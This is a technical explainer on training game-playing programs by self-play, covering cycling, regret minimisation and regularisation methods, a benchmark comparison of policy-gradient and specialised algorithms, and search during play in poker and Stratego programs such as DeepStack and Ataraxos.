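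| Game | Naive self-play, during training | Naive self-play, final | Best method with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Othello | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi (3×4 board) | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Hex (11×11 board) | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Animal Shogi, naive self-play became steadily harder to exploit. It also beat both other methods, winning 59% of 2,048 games against one and 67% against the other. Savcı concludes that naive self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so a remedy for cycling only holds the agent back. The remedies helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello, where naive self-play barely improved.

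The conclusion about Animal Shogi is reasonable, since a cycling policy would be unlikely to improve at each of the three measurements. The evidence for cycling in Connect Four and Othello is weaker. An agent can also remain exploitable because it learns slowly or never meets important positions, and Savcı attributes the flat result in Hex to the game being too hard for the learner. Matches between saved versions would be a more direct test. Training is making progress if each version beats all the earlier ones, while a loss to an older version means something has gone wrong. With eight runs per game and no search, the comparison doesn't predict what an AlphaZero-style program would do.

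### Cycling and forgetting

A new version may also lose to an old one because it has forgotten a skill, even if their strategies don't form a ring. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on new games can damage skills it no longer practises. Suppose a chess network learns to defend against a certain opening attack. Once the attack stops working, its copy stops playing it, so the defence no longer appears in the training games and later updates gradually erase it. An old version that still plays the attack may then win.

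The game itself causes cycling, even in a learner with a perfect memory. In Savcı's rock-paper-scissors runs, the policy was a list of three probabilities, so it had no skills to forget. It moved from rock to paper because paper was the right reply at the time, and any policy that always plays paper loses to scissors. In the chess example, by contrast, a single policy could handle both the old attack and the new openings.

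Training one policy against both the old version that wins and the recent versions that lose to it can help distinguish forgetting from a cycle in the game itself. If the policy learns to beat them all, the earlier loss was probably due to forgetting rather than the game. If every gain against one opponent brings an equal loss against another, the opponents form a cycle. For example, no policy averages more than zero against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors players.

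Failing to beat them all is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or the training too short. The three versions in the Xiangqi ring may have had styles that countered one another, or each may have lost a skill that an earlier one had.

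## Averaging and regularisation as cures for cycling

Researchers deal with cycling by averaging or regularisation. Averaging lets the policies cycle and uses the average of all of them. Regularisation pulls the policies towards a reference policy, so that the cycles shrink and the final policy itself converges. Averaging methods are older and have stronger guarantees, but regularisation suits neural networks better.

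### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that its average policies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Average all the policies found so far, giving each the same weight.
3. Find a best response to that average, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

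Each new policy is now a best response to the whole history of policies instead of only the latest one. The loop is otherwise the same as the best-response loop that cycled through rock, paper and scissors. The table shows ten rounds, with both players using the same list of policies. When two throws are equally good responses, the new policy plays the one that was not played in the previous round.

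| Round | New throw | Rock–paper–scissors count | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1–0–0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1–1–0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1–2–0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1–2–1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1–2–2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1–2–3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2–2–3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3–2–3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4–2–3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Paper | 4–3–3 | 0.10 |

The new throws still cycle, and each one alone has exploitability 1. The average after $t$ rounds has exploitability $1/t$.

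That speed depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to keep playing the old throw whenever two are equally good, the streaks grow from 3 throws to 6, 9, 12 and so on, and exploitability falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. After 10,000 rounds, exploitability is about 0.008 instead of 0.0001.

In a game with several moves, the right way to average old policies is to draw one at random before each game and follow it to the end, as Rudolph and colleagues explain. Averaging the move probabilities in each situation gives a different result. Suppose policy A reaches a certain position in 90% of its games and always bets there, while policy B reaches it in 10% of its games and never bets there. A player who picks A or B with equal probability before each game will bet in 90% of the games that reach the position, whereas averaging the two policies' betting probabilities there gives 50%.

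### Why low regret is enough

Fictitious play needs a full best response every round. A cheaper approach asks each player only to keep regret low. Over $T$ rounds with policies $\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^t$, player 1's regret is the extra payoff per round that the best single policy would have earned in hindsight:

$$R_1 = \max_{\pi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\pi_2^t) - J(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)\big].$$

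Player 2's regret $R_2$ has the same form with the signs reversed, because player 2 wants $J$ to be low. A fixed policy's average payoff against $\pi_2^1,\dots,\pi_2^T$ equals its payoff against the average policy $\bar\pi_2$, and the same goes for $\bar\pi_1$. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_{\pi} J(\pi,\bar\pi_2) - \min_{\pi} J(\bar\pi_1,\pi) = 2\,\text{expl}(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2).$$

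The exploitability of the average policies equals the mean of the two players' regrets. If both players reduce their regret to 0.01, their average policies have an exploitability of 0.01, even if the current policies are still cycling.

Regret matching is a simple rule that drives regret to zero. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy played. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. Suppose a player throws rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

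### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A policy for poker covers an enormous number of situations, and no program can keep a regret total for every complete policy. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues solved this problem in 2007 with counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs regret matching separately in each situation. For player $i$ in situation $s$, the value of action $a$ is

$$v_i(s,a) = \sum_{h \in s} p_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a),$$

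where $h$ runs over the full positions that the player cannot tell apart, $u_i(h,a)$ is the player's expected payoff after taking $a$ there, and $p_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to $h$. The formula leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had steered towards $s$ on purpose. That is the counterfactual part, and without it a player who avoids a situation would never learn to play it better. With these weights, low regret in every situation guarantees low regret in the whole game.

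In the game with one high or low card, for example, player 1 always bets with the high card and starts by bluffing with half of low cards, and player 2 starts by calling half of all bets. With a low card, bluffing loses half a chip on average and stopping loses a whole one. Player 1 holds a low card half the time, so the weighted values are −0.25 and −0.5. The current policy's value is midway between them, which gives bluffing a regret of +0.125 and stopping −0.125. Player 2's weighted values are −0.5 for calling and −0.75 for folding, so calling also gets +0.125. In round two, player 1 bluffs with every low card and player 2 calls every bet. Bluffing now loses more than stopping, and by round four player 1 no longer bluffs. The policies keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which player 1 bluffs with a third of low cards and player 2 calls two thirds of bets.

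Old totals slow the method down. Folding earns more than calling from round three onwards, but its total after round two is −1.125, so player 2 keeps calling every bet until round six. The variant CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, and player 2 then starts folding in round four. Another variant, discounted CFR, shrinks all the totals every round, halving the negative ones.

Rudolph and colleagues ran these methods for 512 rounds on small board games with hidden moves. In phantom tic-tac-toe, neither player sees the other's marks. Dark hex is a 3×3 version of Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's stones. A player who tries an occupied cell normally picks another, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" version of each game. The table gives the exploitability of the average policies.

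| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.102 | 0.287 | 0.193 |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| CFR+ | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

These programs store a separate entry for each of the 6 to 27 million situations in the game and update all of them every round, which isn't feasible in larger games.

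### Averages and neural networks

A neural network can represent a policy for a large game without a table, but averaging the policies of several networks is difficult. Averaging their parameters does not average their policies, so the midpoint between a network that plays rock and one that plays scissors might play anything. Storing every old network and drawing one at random before each game gives the correct average, but a long training run produces thousands of networks.

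Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, gives each player two networks. The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from recent games, and the average-policy network learns to imitate the best-response network's behaviour over the whole of training. Before each game, a player picks the best-response network with 10% probability (the usual default) and the average-policy network otherwise. Each best-response network therefore mostly faces the opponent's average policy, as fictitious play requires.

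Whenever a player uses its best-response network, the program adds the situations and chosen actions to a memory that holds about two million examples. Once the memory is full, new examples replace random old ones with a probability that falls over time, so the memory stays an even sample of everything the network has done. Situations enter the memory as often as the best-response networks reach them, which gives the correct weights from the earlier betting example without extra calculation.

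The method has practical drawbacks. Finding each best response requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the game keeps changing while the network trains. The researchers deploy the average-policy network, which adds its own errors when it imitates the best responses.

Counterfactual regret minimisation is even harder to combine with learning from sampled games, because each sample visits only a few situations. The most direct solution divides each result by the probability of sampling it. A line of play that comes up once in 1,000 games then has its result multiplied by 1,000, and a network has trouble learning from such erratic numbers. ESCHER, a 2023 method, avoids the division by training a network to estimate position values. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that it must collect its data with a player that moves uniformly at random, which may rarely reach the positions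 that matter.

Averaging parameters can work when the networks are nearly the same. To test their poker agent in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) use a running average of the parameters from the last several thousand updates, which smooths out the noise of single updates. Averaging wouldn't help with a policy that cycles widely, because networks from distant points in the cycle have little in common.

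### A pull towards a reference policy

Regularisation tries to make the last policy good enough to use. Samuel Sokota, who later worked on the Stratego program Ataraxos, published a simple version with colleagues in 2023 under the name magnetic mirror descent. In each situation, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\Big].$$

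KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The update balances three things:

- **Payoff.** $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$ against the current opponent, so $\sum_a \pi(a)q(a)$ rewards policies that win more.
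- **The pull.** $\rho$ is the reference policy, or magnet, and $\alpha$ sets how much it costs to move away from it.
- **The step size.** The term with $1/\eta$ penalises a large change from the current policy $\pi_t$. A small $\eta$ makes the steps small.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

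With $\alpha = 0$ this is the multiplicative weights rule, which moves rock-paper-scissors players away from the uniform mix. If the reference is uniform, the pull divides the log-odds between any two actions by $1+\alpha\eta$ at every step. When $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, the finite steps push the policy outwards by about 0.17% per step near the uniform mix, and the pull shrinks the distance by about 1%. The distance therefore halves about every 84 steps, and the last policy converges.

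Rock-paper-scissors flatters the method, because its equilibrium happens to be the uniform policy. In most games the reference is in the wrong place. Return to the game with payoff $xy$, where the players circle the equilibrium at zero, and pull them towards a reference point $(m,n)$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y - \alpha(x-m), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x - \alpha(y-n).$$

The circling now dies away in proportion to $e^{-\alpha t}$, but the players come to rest where the pull and the payoff balance. If the reference is at distance $d$ from the equilibrium, the resting point is at distance

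$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\,d.$$

A weaker pull makes the result more accurate but convergence slower. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the players' distance from the resting point halves about once a lap, and their final error is about a tenth of the reference's distance $d$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the error is a hundredth of $d$, but halving the distance takes 11 laps.

The error can be small enough to ignore. In the one-card game with a uniform reference and $\alpha = 0.1$, player 1 bluffs with about 37% of low cards instead of 33%, and player 2 calls 68% of bets instead of 67%. These policies have an exploitability of about 0.013 chips per game.

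### Weakening the pull or moving the reference

One way to remove the error is to anneal the pull, weakening it as training goes on. Fan and Farina keep $\alpha$ at 0.1 for the first 500 rounds and then lower it in proportion to one over the square root of the round number, so it reaches 0.05 at round 2,000. They reduce the policy's learning rate faster, to a quarter of its starting value by the same round. In the $xy$ game with simultaneous steps, the pull is stronger than the outward push only if $\alpha$ is more than about half the step size, so weakening the pull without shrinking the steps would bring the cycling back.

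Regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, keeps the strength of the pull constant and moves the reference instead. It trains for a while with the reference fixed, then makes the current policy the new reference, and repeats. In the $xy$ game with $\alpha = 0.1$, each round cuts the remaining distance to the equilibrium to a tenth if the players settle before the reset. The pull vanishes at the equilibrium because the policy and its reference coincide there.

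Savcı tests a reference that moves all the time: the running average of the policy's own past. In a matrix game, the update first takes an ordinary learning step to a provisional policy $\tilde x$ and then moves part of the way to the average $\bar x_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\tilde{x} + \beta\,\bar{x}_t.$$

Each step shrinks the gap between the policy and its average by a factor of $1-\beta$, which turns steady circling into a slow inward spiral. Savcı proves that the last policy converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture, and it fails when $\beta$ is too large. The policy and its average then settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, and exploitability stays at about 0.1. On the same games, exploitability fell to about $10^{-7}$ without the pull towards the average, because the learning step already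 allowed for how the payoffs were changing and converged on its own.

Another danger with neural networks is that a strong pull towards a reference that is far out of date drags the policy back to an old, weak version of itself. Savcı calls this a collapse and measures how it depends on the reference's lag, the number of updates by which it trails the policy. A snapshot kept for $K$ updates has a lag that climbs from 0 to $K$, with a mean of $K/2$. A running average that moves a fraction $r$ of the way to the current policy at each update has a steady lag of about $1/r$.

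With $K = 200$ and $r = 0.01$, both references have a mean lag of about 100, but the snapshot's lag peaks at 200. Across four strengths of pull with ten random seeds each, 10 of the 40 snapshot runs collapsed and none of the running-average runs did. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. But none of these collapses occurred at the standard strength of pull, where the two methods also scored the same to within the noise. Shortening $K$ to 100 removes the difference. Over the whole grid of settings, which includes very slow averages that also collapse, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable.

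The running average is therefore a slightly safer default, though the evidence is modest and comes from one researcher's small experiments. Which moving reference is used seems to matter much less than avoiding a stale one. Using no reference may be better where naive self-play doesn't cycle, as in Savcı's runs on Animal Shogi.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary policy gradients?

For about a decade, most researchers assumed that games with hidden information needed algorithms designed for them. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy gradient methods already have the three ingredients of magnetic mirror descent. The most common of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the expected payoff and limits how far the probability of an action can change in one update. It also usually includes a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.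 For $n$ actions,

$$\text{entropy}(\pi) = \log n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{uniform}),$$

so an entropy bonus is a pull towards the uniform policy. If magnetic mirror descent works, PPO ought to work too.

They compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, the related phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were neural fictitious self-play, ESCHER, regularised Nash dynamics, and PSRO, which trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of stored ones. The test games were both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, both versions of dark hex, and liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. Each has millions of situations, whereas Leduc poker, which most earlier papers used, has 936. A new program could still calculate exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

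For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then ran the best five combinations with ten new seeds each, so that lucky runs in the first stage could not inflate the final scores. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each 10 million steps long, took more than 345,000 processor hours.

The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO was close to the worst possible score. In each of the four board games, half of its 50 settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, and even the best tenth only got down to between 0.72 and 0.80. For comparison, when the study's own implementation of magnetic mirror descent was checked against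 earlier results, its approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex.

Direct matches gave similar results. The table shows PPO's average winnings per game against three of the specialised methods. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each side moves first in half the games.

| Game | Situations (millions) | v. neural fictitious self-play | v. ESCHER | v. PSRO |
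|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | +0.09 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 | +0.22 | +0.52 | +0.31 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

The other two generic methods scored within 0.04 of PPO in every cell. Liar's dice has no draws, so a result of +0.49 there means winning about three games in four.

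PPO probably looked weak in earlier papers because its entropy bonus was too small. The best settings had a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Those defaults come from single-agent problems, where randomness mainly helps with exploration and the best final policy can be deterministic. A researcher who used them in a game of hidden information was applying almost no regularisation and would have seen the cycling that theory predicts.

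### The case for specialised methods

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not proved their hypothesis. They expected the specialised methods to lose and did the tuning themselves, though they published all the runs and gave each algorithm the same number of trials. In most cases the settings stayed within a factor of eight of the defaults, so the tuning could not find good settings outside that range. They tested the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, both of which have many later variants. Most algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a method that starts slowly may do well with more training.

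The games are also fairly similar. Four of the five use a nine-cell board and hide only the opponent's moves. None has poker's large range of payoffs. Ordinary dark hex is an odd test of equilibrium learning because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in that game, but never in the other four.

The strongest argument for the specialised methods is in the earlier table. On the same board games, discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 or less in 512 rounds when it could store the whole game, and no neural method in the comparison came near that. So a researcher with a game that fits in memory should use a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. But the comparison undermines the belief that neural methods derived from it keep this advantage in larger games.

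Convergence proofs also used to exist only for specialised methods, but that is changing. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* proves that a policy gradient method can be sound in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, though the guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last. In *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) prove global convergence even though the optimisation problem is not convex and an ordinary gradient method might be expected to get stuck. Neither result establishes whether these methods converge with a neural network, and Fan and Farina note that PPO has no general convergence theorem in that setting.

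### Noise from random play

Generic policy gradients also have a weakness that is peculiar to games where good play is random. PPO updates each action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. It normally estimates this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). A second network, the critic, predicts the value $V$ of each position, and the estimate adds up the surprises after the action:

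$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\lambda\gamma)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards (1 in these games), and $\lambda$, usually close to 1, sets the weight on later surprises.

Fan and Farina show that the advantage estimate stays noisy even with a perfect critic. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies chooses heads and keeps it hidden while player 2 tosses a fair coin. Choosing heads has an advantage of 0, but with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate equals the game's outcome, +1 or −1, because it includes the randomness of player 2's choice. This noise fades as the players stop experimenting in a game where the best policy is deterministic, but it never fades at an equilibrium that requires random play.

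Their remedy is a critic that predicts a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. During training it sees both players' hidden information, though the policy does not. The value of a position is then the average over the actions the player might take, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0}(\lambda\gamma)^k\big[r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\big].$$

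Once player 2's coin has landed, $Q$ already accounts for the result. If the critic is exact, every bracket is zero and the estimate for heads is zero in every game. A poor critic replaces the noise with its own errors, so the gain depends on how well the critic learns.

Fan and Farina tested the method on liar's dice and the abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, with five seeds each. Its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every tuned baseline, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, and it used about 5% more computation. The baselines also did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that even the winning methods there had room to improve.

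The same design works in much larger games. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the design beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.152 points per game and overtook it after about 40% as many training steps. In two-player no-limit poker, it won 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand against Slumbot over a million hands, without using search during play. Fan and Farina don't regard the poker result as decisive. Their method still includes a pull towards the uniform policy, so it improves on the generic approach without returning to averaging.

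## Search at play time when information is hidden: poker and Stratego

Search during play added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero. For a long time, most poker programs instead worked out a complete strategy in advance and only looked up their moves during the match. Search is harder in poker because a position with hidden cards has no fixed value for a program to find.

### The value of a bluff

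The earlier one-card betting game is enough to show the problem. When player 1 bets, folding costs player 2 one chip. Calling wins two chips against a bluff and loses two against a high card. If a fraction $p$ of bets are bluffs, calling earns an average of

$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2,$$

which beats folding when $p$ is above one quarter. The table shows how player 2's best reply depends on player 1's habits, and what a bluff is worth against that reply.

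| High cards player 1 bets | Low cards player 1 bets | Share of bets that are bluffs | Calling earns player 2 | Best reply | A bluff earns player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0% | −2 | Fold | +1 |
| All | One third | 25% | −1 | Either | −1 if player 2 calls two thirds of bets |
| All | All | 50% | 0 | Call | −2 |
| Half | One third | 40% | −0.4 | Call | −2 |

In the last row, player 1 bluffs exactly as often as at equilibrium but has stopped betting half of the high cards, and a bluff now loses two chips instead of one. Player 2 can't tell whether a bet comes from a low card or a high one, so the value of betting a low card depends on how player 1 would have played a high card. In chess, by contrast, a position is worth the same however the players reached it.

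Player 2 has a related problem. Suppose player 2 knows that one bet in four is a bluff and searches for the best reply. Calling and folding both earn −1 on average, so always folding looks as good as any other reply. But if player 2 always folds, player 1 can bet with every card and win one chip per game instead of a third of a chip. Player 2 needs to call two thirds of bets to make bluffing unprofitable, and a search that starts after the bet leaves out player 1's decision to bluff. More generally, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) state in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, the best strategy in one part of a game can depend on the strategy in parts that play never reached.

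### Re-solving poker during play

A program can still solve part of a game separately if it brings enough information about the rest. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that keeps two lists as it plays:

- **Its own range.** This is the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played so far.
- **The opponent's values.** For each hand the opponent could hold, this is a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn from here.

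In the one-card game, player 2's list of limits would be −1 for a low card and 5/3 for a high card, the amounts player 1 earns by betting each card at equilibrium. If player 2 calls a fraction $c$ of bets, player 1 earns $1 - 3c$ by betting a low card and $1 + c$ by betting a high card. The low-card limit requires $c$ to be at least two thirds, and the high-card limit requires it to be at most two thirds. Player 2 must therefore call exactly two thirds of bets, which recovers the equilibrium policy without solving player 1's decision again.

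DeepStack repeats this kind of calculation, called re-solving, whenever it has to act:

1. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current bets and face-up cards.
2. It runs counterfactual regret minimisation on the tree, using the two lists.
3. It draws an action from the resulting policy and then discards the policy.
4. It updates its range with Bayes' rule and takes new limits for the opponent from the solution.

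When the dealer turns over another card, DeepStack removes the hands that have become impossible and switches to the limits it calculated for that card. It doesn't need to update the hands or the limits after the opponent acts, so it doesn't have to treat an unusual bet as some other amount it had prepared for.

Solving the rest of the hand would take too long except near the end, so DeepStack looks at most four actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what happens afterwards. The value of a position depends on what both players are likely to hold, so the network takes both ranges, the pot and the face-up cards as input and returns a value for every possible hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained their main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved. The program also considers only a few bet sizes. These shortcuts reduce a game with about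 $10^{160}$ decision points to pieces with about $10^7$, and one gaming graphics card solves each piece in under five seconds.

If the network's error is below $\epsilon$ and the solver runs for $T$ rounds, the strategy's exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game. Running the solver four times as long halves the second term, but only a better network reduces the first. The theorem doesn't apply to the version that played people, because it considered so few bet sizes.

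Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus combined re-solving with the older approach of storing a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. It started from the stored strategy, then solved later parts of the game in more detail as it reached them. Earlier programs treated an unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes in their simplified game. Brown and Sandholm instead solved a new part of the game that included the actual bet. They found that this worked much better, and that repeating it as the hand went on greatly reduced exploitability.

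### Results in poker

Professional poker players consider 0.05 big blinds per hand a sizable margin. In 2015, a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand. DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016 and won 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands.

Moravčík and colleagues also estimated the margin with a method called AIVAT, which subtracts much of the luck from the results. It uses DeepStack's estimates of each hand's value to measure how much the cards and DeepStack's own random choices helped one side. The corrected margin was 0.486. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, so 3,000 hands gave about as much information as 130,000 would have without it. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and was also ahead of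 the eleventh.

Libratus faced a smaller but more specialised group in January 2017, when it beat four professionals who concentrated on the two-player game.

Local best response, which had won more than three big blinds per hand against earlier programs, lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. This result shows that re-solving removed the large weaknesses that came from simplifying the game in advance. DeepStack could still have been easy to exploit, since local best response looks only one action ahead and a stronger attack might have worked.

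### More players and more hidden states

Pluribus also searched during play when it beat professionals at six-player poker, but the safety argument for re-solving doesn't apply to that game. In two-player poker, DeepStack loses only what its opponent wins, so limiting the opponent's winnings also limits DeepStack's losses. With six players, an opponent who gains nothing by changing strategy can still shift chips from Pluribus to another player.

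The number of hidden states creates a different obstacle. DeepStack's lists need only 1,326 entries, one for each hand a player could hold in Texas hold'em. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board. The players then take turns moving a piece, usually trying to capture the enemy flag, and learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. A player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, too many to store in a list. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers behind the Stratego program Ataraxos, says that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale in this setting".

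### DeepNash

DeepNash, the first program to reach expert level at Stratego, chose its moves directly from a trained network, without search. DeepMind (2022) explained that the game was too complex for the tree search that had worked in Go. DeepNash trained its network through self-play with regularised Nash dynamics, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy that changes during training.

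DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022, and Zhang and colleagues report that it ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues, who later built Ataraxos, argue that this result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most good players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

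Another result supports this argument, though the builders of a rival program have an interest in making it. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in a public demonstration at the 2023 world championship. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between DeepNash and Ataraxos, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

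### How Ataraxos learns

Sokota and colleagues released their paper on Ataraxos in 2025 and revised it in 2026, and *Nature* published it that September. The program learns through self-play with two networks. The setup network fills one square at a time, taking into account the pieces already placed. The move network chooses moves and predicts the chances of a win, loss or draw. The move network's training games start from these setups, and the results of those games train both networks.

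Training uses a policy gradient with a pull towards a reference policy. For the move network, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The setup network instead has an entropy bonus, which favours varied setups.

Training starts with a strong pull and large updates, and both decrease over time. The move network's pull starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 rounds, then falls to a twentieth of that by round 35,000. The strong pull at the start allows large updates and fast early progress, and lowering the two together keeps cycling from returning.

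The program remained weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play soon lost most of its randomness. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

The researchers tested whether training had cycled through strategies instead of improving by playing 22 saved versions of the program against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, although this test can't reveal a weakness that all the versions shared.

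The main training run took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and used 163 million games. Including the belief network used for search, training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. These figures cover the final training runs and leave out the cost of developing the methods.

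### How Ataraxos searches

Once the setup and move networks are trained, a third network, called the belief network, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games between copies of the finished program, where the identities of those pieces are known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. For example, if it has already predicted that one piece is the marshal, it can avoid predicting a second, because each player has only one. The program can therefore sample plausible arrangements without listing all the possible ones.

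Before each move in the Niemeijer series, Ataraxos did the following:

1. It drew a set of possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For every legal move and every arrangement, it played that move and then let the move network choose the next 39 moves for both sides. Researchers call each such continuation a rollout.
3. It used the move network to evaluate the positions at the end and averaged the results for each legal move.
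4. It made one further update to its policy for the current position and drew its move from the result.

The program ran about 1,000 rollouts per turn. If it had 25 legal moves, it would try each one against about 40 arrangements. AlphaGo Zero searches during training as well as during play and teaches its network to copy the results, while Ataraxos searches only after training has finished.

The update in the last step is magnetic mirror descent, the regularised rule from the previous section. If $\hat q(a)$ is the average value of move $a$, $\rho$ the reference policy and $\pi_\theta$ the move network's policy, the new policy is

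$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \big[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{\beta}\big]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002,\ \beta = 0.02.$$

A win has a value of 1 and a loss has a value of −1. Suppose the network and the reference policy rate two moves equally, but the rollouts suggest that one of them raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, with no change in the chance of a draw. The value of that move is then 0.02 higher, and the search chooses it over the other 71% of the time. A difference of five percentage points raises this to 99%.

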